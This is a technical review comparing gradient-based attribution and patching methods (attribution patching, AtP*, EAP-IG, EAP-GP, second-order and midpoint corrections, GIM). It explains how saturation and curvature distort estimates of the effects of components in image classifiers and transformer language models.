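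Using the classifier to guide the generator can cause gradient problems before attribution begins. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* generated retinal images with a diffusion model and found that an ordinary classifier's gradients were often too weak to move the image to the target class. This happened more when adding disease to a healthy retina than when removing it. The study obtained realistic changes with the help of a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. It attributes the difficulty to the gradients of ordinary classifiers, which don't correspond to meaningful changes, though saturation may also have weakened the gradients.

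Testing the generated images on other classifiers can provide a partial check. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* altered images of tumour tissue to change the predicted status of a genetic marker. Three independently trained classifiers changed their predictions in the intended direction, which makes it less likely that the edits merely exploited a quirk of one network. Their agreement does not show that they all used the same pixels.

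### Discarded pairs and copied pixels

Eckstein and colleagues discarded translations that did not reach the 0.8 threshold. They acknowledge that the remaining pairs may be a biased sample, and that the method is unsuitable when every image needs an explanation. Their scores therefore cover only images that the generator could translate successfully. An attribution method might rank differently on the rest, which could include images with unusual features or predictions that are hard to change.

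Copying pixels can also leave seams or half of an object in the hybrid, and the classifier may respond to those instead of the copied feature. Smoothing the masks reduces sharp edges but also copies pixels that the attribution method did not select. The random masks partly control for these effects because their pixels are copied in the same way, but scattered pixels don't produce the same artefacts as a compact region.

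*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (Penzel, 2026) uses an image-editing model to change a meaningful property of an image step by step, instead of copying pixels. The method measures how the prediction responds over the whole series of edits, so it can detect a steep change later in the series even if the response is flat at the original image. The result describes the effect of the property, not the contribution of each pixel, and it still depends on how cleanly the editing model changes that property.

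Generating pairs also takes a lot of computing. Eckstein and colleagues trained 45 cycle-GANs for the ten digits and 15 for the six neurotransmitters, and used about 320 days on a single graphics processor in total. They expect translation to fail for classes as different as mice and trees, so their results cover only pairs that look alike. Two unrelated photographs would differ in far more irrelevant pixels than the synapse pairs did, so the endpoint gradient would have to correct for much more than it did on the images where it matched IG.

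## The same error in language-model patching

Researchers often compare a language model's answers to two prompts to find which internal components account for the difference. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use two prompts that name a city and ask for its country, one with Barcelona and the other with Beijing. Activation patching measures each component's role by running the model on the Barcelona prompt, replacing one internal activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, letting the rest of the computation run, and recording how much the output changes.

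Measuring each effect by patching takes another run of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between components in the smallest version of GPT-2. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) produces 2.7 billion neuron activations. Neel Nanda therefore proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass.

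Let a be an activation on the first prompt, a + δ its value on the second, and M a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ

Attribution patching applies gradient × difference to internal activations instead of input features, taking the gradient at one endpoint, the first prompt. Running the model once more with a single component patched gives that component's exact effect, so researchers can measure the linear approximation's error directly, which they can't do for a pixel's share of a prediction.

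### Attention weights as sigmoids

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position it can read from. The product of the query and key j, divided by a constant, gives a score u_j, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

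s_j = exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

If a patch changes only key j, the other scores stay fixed. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u_j) gives

s_j = σ(u_j − log Σ_{k≠j} exp(u_k))

The attention weight is a sigmoid of the scaled and shifted query-key product. If a head ignores a word on one prompt and attends to it on the other, the weight moves from one flat end of the sigmoid to the other. When the sigmoid's argument goes from −5 to 5, the weight rises by 0.987, but the first-order estimate from either endpoint is 0.066, just as for a classifier's probability. Patching a query changes all the scores at once, so the weights behave like softmax probabilities with several classes.

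Kramár and colleagues found this failure in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, they ranked the parts of the attention heads by true effect and by estimated effect. Many keys and queries with large true effects ranked far too low in the estimates. In many of these cases, patching the key or query substantially changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation had hidden the effect.

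They fixed the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the tangent only for the rest of the model. For a patched key or query, they calculate the new attention weights s′ and estimate the effect as

(s′ − s)·∂M/∂s

Suppose the attention weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993 and each unit of attention adds 3 to the output. Ordinary attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.20, while the corrected version gives the true value, 2.96. Like DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the correction replaces the slope of the saturating step with a measured difference. Correcting all keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward runs.

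Kramár and colleagues also found effects that attribution patching missed because opposing contributions nearly cancelled. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the tangent approximation gives −0.99 for the second contribution, the estimated effect is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To disrupt such cancellation, they set the gradient through one layer to zero, repeat this for each layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Their method, AtP*, combines this with the softmax correction. On the city prompts, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention components.

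They intend attribution patching to rank components using little compute, so that activation patching can then check the top of the list. An overestimate wastes one run, but an underestimate can keep an important component from being checked. Even without the corrections, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other methods they tested. With both corrections, it missed only a small minority of them. They measured the output by its log-probability, whose gradient also shrinks when the model is confident, but this shrinks the estimates for all components on a given prompt by the same factor.

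### Individual estimates and whole circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of connections (edges) that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply the tangent estimate to every edge and keep those with the largest scores. They call this edge attribution patching (EAP). In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they found only a weak relationship between each edge's score and its true effect (R² = 0.27).

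The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The weak correlation can explain the slope without any such bias. For an ordinary regression line, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27 = 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. The estimated and true effects were about equally spread out, but they often differed for individual edges.

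The gradient overestimated the effect of some edges. For one of the largest outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its value on the first prompt to its value on the second. The output rose and then levelled off, so the tangent at the start predicted too large an increase. The output also rose and levelled off for the other outliers they examined. In the two-feature example with a hidden unit that switches off halfway, the gradient at (0, 0) overestimated the effect of x₁ for the same reason.

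Despite these errors, EAP was better than a method based on activation patching at recovering circuits previously mapped by hand on two of three tasks. Choosing edges requires only a rough separation between important and unimportant ones. Running the slower method on the edges EAP selected improved the results further.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

The endpoint gradient fails completely when the output measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero. EAP then gives every edge a score of zero, however large the edge's effect.

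Hanna and colleagues avoid this with EAP-IG, which takes gradients at several blends of the two prompts. A blend of two sentences isn't a sentence, so they blend the vectors that represent the words. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(a′_u − a_u)·(1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(blend k)

where a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the two prompts, L is the measure to be explained and ∇_v is its gradient with respect to the input of v. Five blends were enough.

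They tested circuits in GPT-2 by replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the second prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit alone keeps the model's full performance on the first prompt, and 0 means it does no better than the model does when given the second prompt. On subject–verb agreement, which contrasts prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", EAP's circuits scored zero until they included 1,000 edges. The smaller circuits lacked the edge that carries the words into the first MLP, but EAP-IG's circuits included it. On a task about capital cities, EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size.

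In a name task, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John that stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to, and it should continue with "Mary". When the measure was the difference between the two names' logits, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching exceeded 0.8.

EAP-IG produced better circuits than EAP, although its estimates were not consistently more accurate. Hanna and colleagues found that its total error, measured against activation patching, was sometimes larger than EAP's. Its scores correlated better with the true effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and it was better at identifying roughly the 50 most important edges. But EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true one.

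This mixed result makes sense because EAP-IG changes all activations together as it blends the prompts. The gradient for one edge therefore reflects changes everywhere else in the model, and integrating it doesn't give the effect of patching that edge alone. Each edge's activation may also follow a curved path between its two values, in which case multiplying its total change by the average gradient doesn't give the exact integral. These edge scores therefore lack the completeness of ordinary IG.

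Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*EAP-GP*, NeurIPS 2025) examined the gradient for one edge along the straight line between the two prompts of the name task. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line, and most of the change happened in between. Input pairs with confident, opposite predictions show this pattern. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that follows the gradient of the distance between the model's current output and its output on the second prompt.

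At a circuit size of 2.5% of GPT-2's edges, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Performance kept, name task | Performance kept, year task | Time, name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the year task, the model has to complete a date range with a later year. EAP-GP does much better than plain EAP on the name task but only slightly better on this one, where plain EAP was already close to the maximum.

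Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding flat stretches. Flat stretches waste some of the five samples, but they do not make an exact average wrong, because a gradient near zero is the correct contribution where the output hardly responds. EAP-GP also departs from exact integration. It multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, whereas the exact rule for a curved path multiplies each gradient by the step taken there. Its steps all have the same length, and the algorithm does not ensure that the last one ends at the second prompt's activation. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. The published results support using EAP-GP to select edges, but not to estimate their effects.

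EAP-IG has become a common choice. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to locate knowledge to edit, on the grounds that plain gradients saturate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it with five steps to find components that make a model overstate its confidence in wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, several early-layer MLPs scored among the highest, but patching them one at a time did not change the reported confidence. Zhao and colleagues interpret these MLPs as relays that don't drive the behaviour on their own. The result could also arise because EAP-IG's gradients come from blends in which everything changes together.

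### Correcting the tangent with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient from the first prompt and add the next term of the Taylor series:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the patched activation, so it includes the curvature of everything that comes after the patch. For an activation with thousands of entries, H would be enormous, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ. A program can compute this vector by taking the gradient, forming its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. In the reported timings, the correction made attribution patching take a little less than three times as long.

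If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ times the distance between any two points on the line, the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, so it shrinks with the cube of the distance instead of the square. This is a large improvement for small changes, but it guarantees little when the two activations are far apart.

The second-order term also provides a warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

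R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|)

A score near 0 means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. The paper suggests using attribution patching for every component and correcting the estimates only for those with high scores.

For large changes, they divide δ into K equal steps and apply the corrected formula at the start of each. Each step has an error of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the total error over K steps is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling K cuts this bound to a quarter.

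They tested the method on attention heads, comparing estimates with activation patching for the five heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Unlike EAP-IG, the IG method in the table averages the gradient while changing only one head's output.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | IG, ten steps |
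|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

On GPT-2, one correction removed a third of the error and five steps removed most of the rest. One of the heads that detect repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested warning threshold of 0.3, but the true relative error was even larger, at 3.4.

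On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the change in activation was too large for the Taylor series, which can diverge between distant points, as it does for the sigmoid.

An attention weight shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch moves the sigmoid's argument from −a to a. The last column uses one gradient, taken at the midpoint. A different result, described below, supports this choice.

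| a | True change | Gradient at start | One correction | Five corrected steps | Gradient at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.575 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.271 | 1.007 | 0.925 | 1.500 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 0.394 | 0.994 | 2.500 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.949 | 4.000 |

At a = 1, one correction makes the estimate worse. At a = 8, it makes the estimate nine times larger, but the estimate still misses 95% of the change. Five corrected steps give a close estimate in every row because some of them reach the steep part of the curve.

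The reliability score for this sigmoid is a·tanh(a/2), which is 0.46 at a = 1, 4.9 at a = 5 and 8.0 at a = 8. The true relative errors for the same values of a are 0.18, 13.8 and 185. The score exceeds 0.3 at all three values, but it grows roughly in proportion to a, while the error grows exponentially.

The score can also miss saturation entirely. In the two-feature example, patching both features as one activation from (1, 1) to (0, 0) lowers the log-odds by 10.5, but the tangent predicts a fall of only 0.5. The Hessian at (1, 1) is zero because the hidden unit is off, so the score is zero and the estimate looks reliable.

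In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. On GPT-2's name task, a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute.

### Steps, midpoints and cost

In each short step of the multi-step correction, adding the second-order term has nearly the same effect as using the trapezoid rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of the step. The trapezoid rule's error also falls as 1/K², with a bound half as large, and it needs no second derivatives. This helps explain why five corrected steps and ten-step IG were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, given that Zhang and Wang count them as using equal compute. The corrected steps did better on the other two.

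Neither method eliminated the error on every task. IG for a single head should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, for the same reason that ordinary IG is complete. Yet on Pythia-410M's name task, its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. On Gemma's factual task, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 percentage points, but both were off by about 40%. Curvature alone doesn't seem to explain these errors. One possibility is that the gradients correspond to a different change from the one the patch makes.

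IG needs ten forward and backward passes for each head, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take 25 days on one GPU for a single task with Llama-3.1-8B. Activation patching needs only one forward pass per head and gives the exact answer, so a correction is worthwhile only if the same passes serve many heads. Zhang and Wang do this by calculating one Hessian product for all components and reading off each component's part. That part also includes terms that multiply the component's change by changes in other components. These terms don't occur when the component is patched alone.

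Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a result that gets rid of the second-order error without a Hessian. They consider patching the model's whole internal state at one location, from h₀ to h₁ = h₀ + Δ. Expanding the output F around the midpoint h̄ gives the same second-order term at both ends, so it cancels in the difference:

F(h₁) − F(h₀) = ∇F(h̄)·Δ + an error of third order in Δ

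Under the same smoothness assumption, the error is at most L₃‖Δ‖³/24, a quarter of the bound for one Hessian correction from the endpoint.

The midpoint gradient works well for small changes but greatly overestimates large ones, as the last column of the sigmoid table shows. It also saves no computation over activation patching, since each location needs its own midpoint run, and one exact run would give the effect directly. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of patching any single direction within the state, though the second-order error generally returns when the patch covers only part of the state.

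### Where the error comes from

Kramár and colleagues trace the missed keys and queries to the attention softmax, the first operation after the patch. Zhang and Wang argue that corrections of this kind are incomplete because most of the error comes from the rest of the network. They measured the curvature of the output with respect to an MLP neuron's input and found it 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and correcting estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

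This comparison leaves out a factor. If a neuron computes y = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z)·∂M/∂y + f′(z)²·∂²M/∂y²

The local contribution is the whole first term, including ∂M/∂y, the effect of the neuron's output on M. Zhang and Wang used only f″(z). Because ∂M/∂y differs greatly between neurons, a weak correlation and a poor correction would be likely even if the activation function caused all the error.

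Their measurements suggest that it causes most of the error for MLP neurons. Replacing a neuron's input z with z′ has exactly the same effect as replacing its output f(z) with f(z′). The two tangent estimates differ only because the first approximates the activation function and the second uses its exact change. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches before the activation function and 4.3% for patches after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. The Hessian correction reduced the errors before the activation function to 11.7% and 15.6%, respectively, so patching after it was still more accurate and required no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the activation function for this reason.

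For attention heads, Kramár and colleagues patched keys and queries, which pass through the head's softmax, while Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, which come after it. That softmax cannot distort the estimate for a head's output, so all the error must arise later, possibly in the softmaxes of later heads. The findings are compatible because attribution patching can fail at any strongly curved step between the patched activation and the model's output. The nearest such step matters most for keys, queries and neuron inputs.

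Zhang and Wang included a version of AtP* in one comparison on Pythia-410M. That version lowered the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the Hessian correction lowered it to 1.0%. But they wrote the version themselves, and they describe it as linearising the softmax in the backward pass, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly. The comparison also left out keys and queries, where the exact softmax should help most.

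### Vanishing gradients without saturation

An attention gradient can vanish even when no weight is close to 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative of the output M with respect to attention score u_j as

∂M/∂u_j = s_j Σ_k s_k(g_j − g_k)

where g_k is the effect on the output of a small increase in weight s_k. If s_j is near 0, the first factor is small. If s_j is near 1, all the other weights are small. These are the sigmoid's two flat ends. But the derivative is also small if the head divides its attention between positions that carry the same information, because then g_j and g_k are equal.

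In their example, a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing one of the first two scores moves its attention to the other position, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both lowers the output to 0. The tangent correctly predicts that changing one score has no effect, and activation patching one score at a time would find the same. Averaging gradients along that one-score path would not help.

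Edin and colleagues therefore estimate what would happen if several scores changed together. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the weights more even and also counteracts saturation. With two positions whose scores differ by 5, the larger weight is 0.993 and s(1 − s) is 0.007. At a temperature of 2, the weight becomes 0.924 and s(1 − s) rises to 0.070. But the temperature doesn't depend on the second prompt, so GIM makes the gradient larger without measuring how far the weight will move.

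GIM also halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product is 20x². Between x = 3 and x = 0, the product falls by 180, but gradient × difference at x = 3 gives 360, so halving gives the right answer. Between x = 3 and x = 1, the product falls by 160, but the halved estimate is 120. The rule is exact here only when the second value is zero, which a second prompt rarely produces.

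GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. The benchmark gives higher scores to circuits whose parts work together, while Zhang and Wang patched one head at a time, so a method that estimates joint effects should do worse on their test.

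RelP, or relevance patching (2025), replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Zhang and Wang say it finds more faithful circuits, but they left it out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail. Its resistance to saturation depends on the propagation rule, since the basic rule can fail at a flat endpoint just as gradient × input does. Guided-AP (October 2026), which Zhang and Wang developed with Minxing Zheng, measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest.
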